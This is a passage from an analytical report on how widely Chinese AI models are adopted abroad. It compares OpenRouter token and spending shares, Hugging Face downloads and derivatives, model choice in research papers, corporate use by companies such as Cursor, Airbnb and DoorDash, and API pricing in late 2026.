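They probably passed that mark. Opus 5.5 had about 7 trillion tokens, so spending on it alone would have matched spending on all six Chinese models if it cost 16 times their average price per token. DeepSeek's two Flash models, among the cheapest available, accounted for 72% of the Chinese tokens. In July, Cheng found that Claude Opus 4.8 cost 89 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Those are list prices for earlier versions, and customers often pay less, but the average gap could easily be 16-fold.

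### What OpenRouter's customers spend their money on

OpenRouter also ranks models by spending on different kinds of task. In November, software accounted for 40.2% of spending on the platform, data processing for 20.8% and finding information for 14.7%, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. Implementation, which means writing the code itself, was the largest subcategory at 16.2%.

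| Model | Country | Share of spending on implementation | Tokens for all tasks, week to 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 22% | about 7 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 10.1% | 4.07 trillion |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | United States | 6.4% | not in the top nine |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | China | 5.2% | 65.1 trillion |

Four of the ten models with the most spending on implementation were Chinese, and a week later three were. Claude models also led most of the other task categories.

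The ranking is better evidence of spending than any calculation from token counts, but it covers only implementation, which is about a sixth of the platform's spending. Opus 5.5's 22% of implementation spending is therefore less than 4% of the platform's total. The token column isn't directly comparable with the spending column because it includes every kind of task.

Even so, customers spent nearly twice as much on Kimi for implementation as on DeepSeek's model, although DeepSeek's had 16 times as many tokens overall. Much of the difference between tokens and money on OpenRouter therefore comes from the difference in price between large and small models. American developers earn more partly because they have more large, expensive models, but Kimi shows that a Chinese developer can sell one too.

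Minevich cites an analysis that gives Anthropic about 12% of all tokens on OpenRouter and roughly half of the spending. Customers would then have paid about seven times as much for each Anthropic token as for the average token from anyone else. Minevich does not name the analysis, and it may be out of date, since the same column puts the platform's traffic at more than 20 trillion tokens a week when it had already reached 69 trillion. If the spending figure is roughly right, Chinese developers together had less than half of the spending, because OpenAI, Google and others also had a share of the remainder.

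Another way to estimate the split is from OpenRouter's income. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that it was earning $140 million a year as of July 2026. With a fee of about 5%, its customers must have been spending around $2.8 billion a year. They were using about 250 trillion tokens a month, so they paid an average of 93 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost at most 28 cents per million. If half of all tokens went to Chinese models at 28 cents per million, those models received about 15% of the money. The true share was probably higher, because Kimi and the larger GLM models cost more, but it would reach half only if Kimi made up a large part of the Chinese models' use.

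When customers switch to a cheaper model, its share of tokens rises more than its share of spending. The American startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek in June, and eWeek reports that this cut its costs for running models by 90%. If two identical companies each spend $10 a day on Claude and one makes the same switch, the Chinese share of their combined tokens rises from zero to 50%. The company that switched now spends $1 a day, so the Chinese share of their combined spending is only 9%. Anthropic loses $10 a day, while DeepSeek, or whoever runs its model, gains $1. A shift like this can seriously reduce American developers' revenue while adding little to that of Chinese developers.

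### Why tokens have grown so much faster than requests

Tokens are also an unsteady measure of use, because the number of tokens per request changes. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests in the week to 6 December 2026, compared with about 1.1 billion a year earlier. Requests grew about sevenfold while tokens grew nearly fortyfold, so the average request went from under 6,000 tokens to about 29,000.

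AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, probably explain most of this. An agent fixing a program may send the model the same files at every step, along with a record of what it has done so far. The computer running the model can cache its work on the repeated part, so the customer pays much less for those tokens, but they still count in full towards the total.

Yicai Global reported in September that cache reads of this kind made up about 90% of the tokens of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and were priced at around 0.6 US cents per million. The model's total for the week to 11 October was 41 trillion tokens. If the proportion was still 90%, about 37 trillion of those were cache reads, and customers paid roughly $220,000 for them.

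The gap between American and Chinese developers is much smaller in requests than in tokens. In the week to 6 December, the four largest American developers received 46.9% of requests and the four largest Chinese ones 43.9%. Among the top ten models, the Chinese ones processed more than six times as many tokens as the American ones. DeepSeek led on both measures, with 30.6% of requests and at least 42% of tokens. Requests are also an imperfect measure, because one may be a short question and another an hour of programming, but they are less affected than tokens by how often an agent sends the same file.

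### Is OpenRouter typical?

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic. In spring 2026, China alone used about 140 trillion tokens a day, according to SUFE, more than 45 times as many as OpenRouter handled. OpenRouter has grown enormously since then, but so has AI use elsewhere.

OpenRouter's small sample of users is probably not typical, because the people most likely to use a router are those who want to compare models and switch between them. A bank that has settled on Claude has little need for a router. It can buy access from Anthropic or through its usual cloud company, and then none of its tokens appear in OpenRouter's ranking. Cheng notes that OpenRouter's customers are more often cost-conscious independent developers and startups than large enterprises. Both biases would make Chinese models look more popular on OpenRouter than they are among businesses in general.

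A few large customers may also be responsible for some of the changes. Traffic for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash rose by more than 461% in the week to 22 November, and the total for American models on the list more than doubled in the week to 9 August. New releases and free offers can cause such jumps, but so can one popular application changing its default model. The weekly totals do not show how many customers used each model, so a developer's gain of ten trillion tokens may come from thousands of companies or just one.

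Customers inside China also make adoption abroad harder to measure. In the 2025 study, 4.95% of tokens came from prompts in simplified Chinese. If customers in China accounted for 5% of tokens in the week to 22 November 2026 and used only Chinese models, excluding them would lower Chinese models' minimum share from 53% to about 50%. Language is a poor guide to location, however, because people in China may send mostly English and code, and people elsewhere may write in Chinese. Asia's 31% of spending is a loose upper limit on China's share, since it also includes India, Japan, Singapore and the rest of the region. The figures for American companies are better evidence of adoption abroad, because these customers mostly have nothing to do with China and Chinese models still reached more than half of their tokens.

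Use of Chinese models is also growing on other services that give access to many models. At Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and runs its own gateway to AI models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had the fastest uptake of any model in 2026. In its first full week, daily tokens grew about 27-fold and the number of customers about 80-fold, according to Quartz. Average use per customer therefore fell by about two-thirds, as it would if many of the newcomers were only trying the model. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel also began to rise in May and June, 华侨网 reports. These figures suggest that the trend extends beyond OpenRouter, but Vercel also serves mainly developers who like to try new models, and it is hard to judge market share from growth rates without a starting level.

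### What businesses pay for

Company spending records show a very different pattern. Ramp, an American expense-management firm, tracks which AI services its customers pay for. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic had a 43.5% share and OpenAI 39.7%, and that both were still growing. Only 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January.

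The 6.1% is a share of businesses, so it cannot be compared directly with a share of tokens. A company that spends $50 on such a platform counts as much as one that spends $5 million. The figure also includes businesses that use these platforms only for American or French models, and leaves out those that run Chinese models themselves or get them as part of another product. But even if the real share were twice as high, most American businesses that pay for AI would not have been paying for a Chinese model that month, when Chinese models processed nearly 60% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter.

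Both findings can be true because the companies that use the most tokens have the strongest reason to look for a cheaper model. A law firm with 40 ChatGPT subscriptions saves little by switching. According to KrASIA, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its AI work to GLM and Kimi, and its chief executive said in June that this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found that the growth of open-weight models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. New customers were still choosing the American companies, which may have hidden cuts by existing ones.

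A report that a well-known company "uses" a Chinese model also does not show how much of the company's work the model does. Airbnb's chief executive said that the company relied heavily on Qwen, according to eWeek. Airbnb later told CNBC that it runs mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese open-weight ones is "limited" and goes only through providers based in the United States, Cheng reports. The company may have changed its practice, or may have become more careful about how it describes it.

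### Developers' revenue

DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarises. This was about ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a Yicai headline, so it took in about as much every nine hours as DeepSeek did in those seven months.

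DeepSeek's revenue averaged about $10 million a month, including sales inside China, so its foreign revenue was lower. OpenRouter's customers were spending around $230 million a month by July, if Asplund's estimate is correct. DeepSeek accounted for nearly 20% of the platform's tokens by then, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Even if DeepSeek's July revenue was twice its average and all of it came through OpenRouter, the company received less than a tenth of what customers spent there.

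DeepSeek's API seems to be profitable despite its low revenue. It had a gross margin of 82.9%, so customers paid far more than it cost to serve them. The company as a whole still lost 715 million yuan over the seven months because of costs that gross margin leaves out, such as research.

DeepSeek also earns nothing when another company runs its open weights, and some of those companies are now much bigger businesses than DeepSeek. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open-weight models for large customers, has passed $1 billion in annual revenue, according to the investor Cynthia Zhang in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*. Fireworks serves other models too, so only part of that revenue comes from Chinese ones. Still, spending on a Chinese model can go almost entirely to an American company, so a ranking of spending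 by model overstates what Chinese developers earn.

Zhang expects Chinese developers' sales to keep growing quickly but does not expect them to match OpenAI's or Anthropic's soon. Moonshot is trying to collect more of the money that others make from its models. In August 2026 it was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them host Kimi K3 in return for up to 30% of the revenue, according to a Reuters report that Nolan cites. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not yet agreed how to divide the revenue or how Moonshot would check how many tokens they sold.

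## Downloaded weights and what is built on them

A download is often the only public trace of a self-hosted model. Chinese models are downloaded far more than American ones, but most of those downloads are of small models from one company, Alibaba, and an unknown number come from inside China.

### What a download count measures

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. A year earlier, the American total was 177 million and the Chinese total was 97 million. Chinese models accounted for about 62% of the downloads in the year to March 2026.

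In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives said Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That figure and Lambert and Brand's cover different periods and probably different sets of models. Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and several other kinds of model, while the committees' figure appears to cover everything on the site.

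Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files, whether a person or a script started the request. Many software companies test their code automatically after every change, and each test may download the model again. A team that runs 50 tests a day can add more than 18,000 downloads a year without anyone using the model for real work. Automated testing inflates the figures for small models most.

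Download counts barely reflect other uses. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the House committees that one of its customised Qwen models helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb may have needed to download that model only once. Cloud companies can also keep their own copies of popular models and serve thousands of customers from them.

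The counts also do not show who is downloading, so we cannot tell how much of the 1.15 billion is adoption abroad. Lambert and Brand have no data on where the requests come from. Even location data would be hard to interpret, since a team in Shenzhen may rent a server in Virginia. People in China can also get weights from ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba, and the totals do not include those downloads.

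Lambert and Brand also changed their method just before Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025. For the period up to 10 July, they used monthly Hugging Face data and removed suspicious spikes. From August, they added their own figures without removing spikes. They give a total of more than 3 billion downloads for the tracked models, but their regional figures include only 2.04 billion. If removing spikes explains the difference, it cut about a billion downloads from the earlier period, and similar spikes may remain in the later one. Growth since mid-2025 is therefore probably exaggerated for both countries, and more so for China, because Alibaba has the most popular small models.

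### One company and its small models

China's lead in downloads comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, which had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese models together had about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama with 476 million.

The table compares the most downloaded Chinese and American model in each size class, using Lambert and Brand's counts for 23 May 2026.

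| Parameters | Leading Chinese model | Downloads, millions | Leading American model | Downloads, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 | Gemma 3 1B | 36.5 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6 |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8 | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6 | GPT-OSS 20B | 68.3 |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3 | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 |
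| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B | 4.4 | GPT-OSS 120B | 37.8 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 |

An American model leads in four of the seven classes. However, three of the seven American models are more than a year older than GPT-OSS, and a cumulative count favours older models. The Chinese advantage is largest among models with fewer than five billion parameters, which also get the most downloads.

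Frontier models account for a minority of downloads. Qwen3-VL-2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had more than eight times as many downloads as R1. Developers choose models like this for narrow jobs, such as sorting messages or reading text from images, where a frontier model would be slow and expensive.

A download of a very large model probably represents more use, because only an organisation with a lot of computing power can run it. DeepSeek had 47% of downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. Some large models are rarely downloaded but heavily used through hosts. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, reached 27% of the tokens that OpenRouter's ten most used open models processed in January 2026, without a matching rise in downloads. Lambert and Brand think downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use. That seems right for countries, since the Chinese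 share rose on every measure, but it does not hold for every model.

### Adoption relative to size

To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads that model m had t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest number of downloads at the same age among leading models in the same size class, b. A model with a score of 1 has as many downloads as the tenth-placed model, and one with a score of 10 has ten times as many. Using tenth place rather than the average prevents one extremely popular model from making all the others look unsuccessful.

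| Model | Developer's country | Size class, parameters | Downloads in first 90 days | Score at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | United States | 100–250 billion | 10.3 million | 21.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | Over 250 billion | 10.4 million | 9.6 |
| GLM-5 | China | Over 250 billion | 8.1 million | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | Over 250 billion | 6.4 million | 5.9 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 billion | 372,000 | 0.8 |
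| GLM 4.7 | China | Over 250 billion | 685,000 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Over 250 billion | 648,000 | 0.6 |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, another American model, scored 11 at 60 days. Lambert and Brand contrast it and GPT-OSS 120B with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7, and suggest that American models are relatively popular for their size. Their data only partly support this, because Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B also did far better than the benchmark.

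The score also depends on how strong the competition is in each size class. Kimi K2.5 had slightly more downloads than GPT-OSS 120B in its first 90 days but less than half the score. Kimi K2.5 is in the largest class, where tenth place took about 1.1 million downloads, while GPT-OSS 120B is in the class below, where it took about 475,000. GPT-OSS 120B was very popular, but having few strong rivals of a similar size also raised its score.

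DeepSeek V3.2's low score covers only its first 90 days. By 23 May 2026 it had 16 million downloads, about 25 times as many as at 90 days, and ranked fourth in its class. The increase could come from new users or from a few automated systems that download the model repeatedly.

### New models made from old ones

People often publish their derivatives on Hugging Face, with a tag naming the original model. Lambert and Brand used these tags to count derivatives, leaving out those with five or fewer downloads and copies only converted to another file format. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's early models were popular, to 4%.

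Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, and the other Chinese developers had about 1% between them. Llama had 11%, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. By March 2026 Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Luong, who argues that wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption.

Making a derivative takes some effort, so it is better evidence of interest than a download. But a count of derivatives gives a student's exercise the same weight as a model that a bank relies on. Lambert and Brand also attribute a spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through their filter. Companies have little reason to publish the models they build for their own products, so the count reflects adoption by researchers and hobbyists better than adoption by businesses.

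### Model choice in scientific papers

Scientific papers name both the model and the authors' institutions, so unlike downloads, they can show whether the people choosing Chinese models are in China. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. The count includes papers that study the models themselves but excludes those whose authors only used one for help with tasks such as writing.

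Many papers compare several models, and including Qwen in a comparison does not mean preferring it. Dunivin therefore looked separately at papers that used only one model family. The share of these using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026. Qwen's share reached 22%, compared with 8.6% for Llama, 6.2% for Gemini, 4% for Claude and 3% for DeepSeek.

These percentages combine all countries. Dunivin also estimated how model choice varied with authors' links to China, using the 48,129 single-family papers for which the first or last author's country was known. The 2026 estimates adjust for research field and publication date. The closed-model column is 100% minus the two open-weight shares.

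| First or last author | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Researchers at Chinese institutions were four times as likely as other researchers to choose a Chinese open-weight model, but slightly less likely to choose an open-weight model from elsewhere. A general preference for open-weight models therefore cannot explain the difference. Dunivin could not separate the effects of price, language, performance and access. Access probably matters, since OpenAI does not offer its service in China.

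The estimate was 15.4% for a third group, papers from outside China whose first or last author has a Chinese name. Dunivin identified these authors with software that compares names with lists of common ones, a method that cannot establish nationality with certainty.

Papers from Chinese institutions made up about a quarter of the 2026 sample. Weighting the three groups by size gives Chinese models a share of roughly 17% across all countries, but only about 10% among papers from outside China. Including China therefore makes adoption elsewhere look more than 60% higher than it is. Download figures have the same problem, but the size of the correction could be quite different because nobody knows what proportion of downloads comes from China.

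Among papers with no observed link to China, the share using Chinese open-weight models rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% by 2026, although these papers still used other open-weight models twice as often.

These estimates leave out most of the single-family papers from 2026 that used Qwen, because Dunivin could establish an author's country for only 39.5% of them. The sample therefore underrepresents open-weight models, which were used in 36% of its 2026 papers, compared with 44% of all single-family papers. The difference between China and other countries is larger than estimated if the missing Qwen papers came mainly from China, but the 9.2% figure is too low if many came from elsewhere. Papers also appear months after the research, so those from early 2026 often reflect choices made in 2025.

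### Products built on Chinese weights

Much of what is known about commercial use comes from a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China, which examined three American companies: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen oppose the use of Chinese models, but many of the investigation's figures come from the companies themselves, which had good reason not to exaggerate how much they use the models.

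Cursor's Composer 2, the coding model based on Kimi, is the best-known case of a company not telling customers that its product was built on a Chinese model. The House committees credit an independent developer with discovering the connection, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Moonshot employees.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi but added substantial training of its own. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor had the right to use Kimi through a commercial licence with Fireworks, the American hosting company. Cursor did not mention Kimi at the release, and neither the additional training nor the licence explains why.

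Cursor had a strong commercial reason to build its own model because its rivals largely determined its costs. It was selling access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their coding products. Starting with Kimi gave Cursor a capable model without the expense of training one from scratch. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the model's successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5 and rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price.

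Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent used 13 models, including Qwen and some from OpenAI and Google. He described Qwen as good, fast and cheap. Fortune (2025) reports that Airbnb used OpenAI's latest models, but not much in the live service, because faster and cheaper ones were available. The agent reduced the number of users who needed a human representative by 15%, but with 13 models involved, it is impossible to say how much of that was due to Qwen.

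The investigation found that, besides the assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, Airbnb uses a second Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls daily. Airbnb describes its use as "limited", which may be true as a share of all its AI work, but these volumes are large.

DoorDash uses a wider range of Chinese models. It told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. That is very little for a company of its size, so the number of families is a better measure of how freely its engineers try models than of how much they depend on them. DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that one, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months. Its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said in July 2026 that a Moonshot model offered better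 quality at a lower cost, according to Fortune (2026).

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Without the investigation, their use of Chinese models would have shown up as a few downloads and almost nowhere in revenue figures or company spending records.

The three companies are not a representative sample. All are American because Congress was investigating American companies, and similar products may be just as common in Europe and Asia, where fewer investigators have looked for them. Fortune reports that the German industrial group Siemens is also experimenting with Chinese models in its daily operations.

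### American and European alternatives

The House China Select Committee has argued that American companies need an alternative to both "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and Chinese open weights. Some American open-weight models are already very popular. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had 79 million downloads by spring 2026, less than a year after their release, while DeepSeek's models had 118 million over a slightly longer period. OpenAI's few open models were also getting more downloads a month than all of Mistral's.

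Nvidia's Nemotron models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. The newer American developers, including Nvidia, IBM and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had about 56 million in total over the same period. Alibaba's Qwen models had 154 million in February 2026 alone. The American developers were gaining users, but there is little sign that they were taking users from Alibaba.

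American models are scarcest among the largest models. In May 2026, only two of the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters were American, and both were versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. A company like Cursor that wanted a strong, recent base for a coding model had more Chinese than American models to choose from. Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra has since become popular on OpenRouter, but it is free there, so its popularity does not show that customers would pay for it.

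Mistral is still the main European alternative, but researchers have been moving away from it. Its models appeared in 20.6% of the papers that compared several model families in 2024 and in 12.1% in 2026. Of the 2026 papers that used only one family, 0.8% used Mistral. Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4, both open-weight models, came out in late 2026, too recently to appear in these figures.

Cursor is moving away from Chinese weights. In June 2026 its chief executive announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, trained from scratch with SpaceX's AI division on over 100,000 chips, according to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026). Huanqiu's *SpaceX整合AI编程版图* (2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, in August and has since renamed the product Grok Build. Anysphere told the House committees that it planned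 to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* (2026). The change depended on SpaceX's enormous computing power, and most companies using Chinese weights have no access to anything comparable. It also did little for American open-weight developers, since Cursor is replacing Kimi with its own model rather than with GPT-OSS or Nemotron.

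## Price and the cost of a finished task

Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase all gave low cost as a reason for using Chinese models. Price matters mainly to businesses like these, since most people who use a free chatbot don't pay for it. But by late 2026 one of the cheapest models was American, and Moonshot charged as much for its newest Kimi as OpenAI did for a comparable GPT. Price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task.

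### Prices in late 2026

The table gives standard API prices in dollars per million tokens. Prices for the larger American models and DeepSeek's V4 Pro come from the developers' own pages: OpenAI's price list, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) gives the prices of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and Blanco's *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (2026) gives those of Kimi and GLM-5.3. The price of GLM-5.3's cached input comes from Cloudflare, an American host, and the small GLM model's prices come from *GLM-5.3-Flash* by SiliconFlow, an Asian host.

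In the hypothetical example job, an agent processes a million tokens, of which 900,000 are repeated text read from the cache, 80,000 are new input and 20,000 are output. The cost excludes the fees some developers charge for cache storage.

| Level | Model | Country | Input | Cached input | Output | Example job | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (off-peak) | China | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.03 | 19 October |
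| Small | GLM-5.3-Flash | China | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.05 | undated |
| Small | GPT-6 Luna | United States | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.03 | 19 October |
| Small | Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $0.27 | 4 October |
| Frontier | DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | China | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $0.11 | 8 September |
| Frontier | GLM-5.3 | China | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $0.43 | 29 October |
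| Frontier | Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.54 | 29 October |
| Frontier | GPT-6.2 Sol | United States | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.45 | 21 November |
| Frontier | Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.90 | 4 October |
| Frontier | Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.62 | 21 November |
| Frontier | GPT-6.2 Astra | United States | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $1.80 | 21 November |

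The two levels are broad, and models at the same level are not equally good. OpenAI, for example, recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

Among the small models, GPT-6 Luna costs less than DeepSeek's model for new input and output but more for cached input, and the example job costs almost the same on both. Among the larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro is by far the cheapest. Output from Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 20 times as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same input and output prices as GPT-6.2 Sol, but its cached input costs twice as much, so the Chinese model costs more for this job.

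DeepSeek doubles its prices on weekdays from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. A company in Singapore, which is in the same time zone, pays the higher price for most of its working day, while a company in New York almost never pays it.

### Why list prices mislead

For agents, the price of cached input can matter more than the output price people usually quote. Claude Fable 5.2 costs nine times as much as GLM-5.3 for output but slightly less for cached input. On the example job, it costs less than four times as much overall.

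Caching saves less on tasks that produce a lot of output. In an example from Anthropic, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 70.5 cents. Reading 40,000 of the input tokens from the cache lowers the bill to 52.5 cents, a saving of only about a quarter, because output accounts for more than half of the original bill.

Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards split text into smaller pieces, which produces about 30% more tokens from the same text, according to Anthropic as quoted by DeepInfra, an American host of open-weight models. A customer who switches from an older Claude model at the same list price therefore pays about 30% more to process the same document.

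Some models also write far more than others before they reach an answer. The blogger shayanspiel, in *Is GLM-5.2 cheaper than the frontier?*, lists 24,000 tokens for MiniMax-M3, 35,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the same price per token, DeepSeek's model would cost about 50% more than MiniMax's. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents' token use could differ up to 30-fold between runs of the same model, according to a summary by the cloud consultancy DoiT.

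The price of an open-weight model also depends on the host. In September, DeepSeek charged $0.66 per million output tokens for V4 Flash off-peak and $1.32 at peak times. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists the same weights at $0.18, or $0.09 for customers who can wait up to a day. Alibaba, another host, raised its output price overnight in October from $0.40 to $1.32, according to *Alibaba quietly tripled DeepSeek prices* (Calloway, 2026). A customer unhappy with one host's price can move to another without changing models.

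Foreign customers sometimes pay more than Chinese ones. According to Blanco's figures, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max costs about $2.48 per million tokens in its Beijing region and $3.00 in Singapore, at a blend of three input tokens to one output token. For the older Qwen-Max, the Singapore price is more than four times the Beijing price. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs about the same everywhere. TechNode (2026) reports domestic prices of 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output, which convert almost exactly to the dollar prices.

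### The $4,811 comparison

Comparing the bill for a whole job would avoid most of these problems. Value The Markets' *AI Workload Costs and Their Impact on U.S. Market Competitiveness* lists what companies charge for a workload as $4,811 on Claude, $3,357 on ChatGPT, $1,071 on DeepSeek, $948 on Kimi and $544 on GLM, but gives no task, model version or original source for these figures.

The original source of these figures is unclear. Developers charge by the token, so the figures must be totals for a particular set of tasks, and they look like the cost of running a benchmark. They may well come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes the cost of running each one through its full set of tests, since that would explain five exact totals for identical work. If so, the $4,811 is the cost of running those tests, and a company with different work could see quite a different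 gap.

The figures are also out of date. The same article describes OpenAI as still considering large price cuts, so the figures probably predate the cuts OpenAI made on 30 July 2026. Prices have since changed so much that the nearly ninefold difference between Claude and GLM can't be used to estimate the gap in November. The totals also don't show how much of the work each model got right.

### Why Chinese models have been cheap

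Many leading Chinese models are sparse, meaning they use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. The computation per token depends mainly on the number of parameters used, so a very large model can cost about as much to run as a much smaller one.

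Sparse models still need enough memory to hold all their parameters. V4.1 Flash requires a server with eight specialised chips, according to Yotta Labs, while its predecessor needed only two. But each token of stored text takes about a quarter as much memory as before, which helps explain why DeepSeek can charge so little for cached input. American developers also use sparse designs, including in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, but they keep the designs of their closed models secret, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the price gap comes from better engineering.

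Competition inside China also pushed prices down. On 22 May 2026, DeepSeek made a 75% cut in the price of V4 Pro permanent (karozieminski, *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*). Xiaomi cut prices for its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% the same month, and in June Tencent's cloud business cut its prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5% (Zhou, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*). Those percentages are the largest cuts on any one item, so the average customer's bill fell by less. Some models were free, such as Tencent's Hy3, and JadeGate's *Chinese LLM Pricing Deep Dive* lists Z.ai's small GLM-4.7-Flash as free with no daily limit.

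DeepSeek earns a high gross margin on its API, although people often assume that Chinese developers accept very thin ones. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business should earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it would bring in six times its cost, for a gross margin of about 83%, almost exactly what DeepSeek reportedly achieved. At that margin, DeepSeek could halve its prices and still cover the cost of running its models.

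Moonshot's margin may have been much smaller. Openzeka, a distributor for Nvidia, tested Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Zhou calculates that at a rental price of $8.99 per chip per hour, processing a million input tokens and a million output tokens would cost about $17.70. Kimi's price for the same tokens was $18. A company that owns its chips pays much less. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a B200, a slightly older chip, costs a large cloud company $1.73 an hour. At that rate, the same work would cost about $3.40. Moonshot's real cost is probably between the two, and caching lowers it further.

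*中国AI涨价美国降价* (龚正, 2026) puts gross margins on Chinese developers' API sales at 20% to 40%. With DeepSeek's figure, this suggests margins vary too much between companies to support any general claim about whether Chinese developers sell at a loss.

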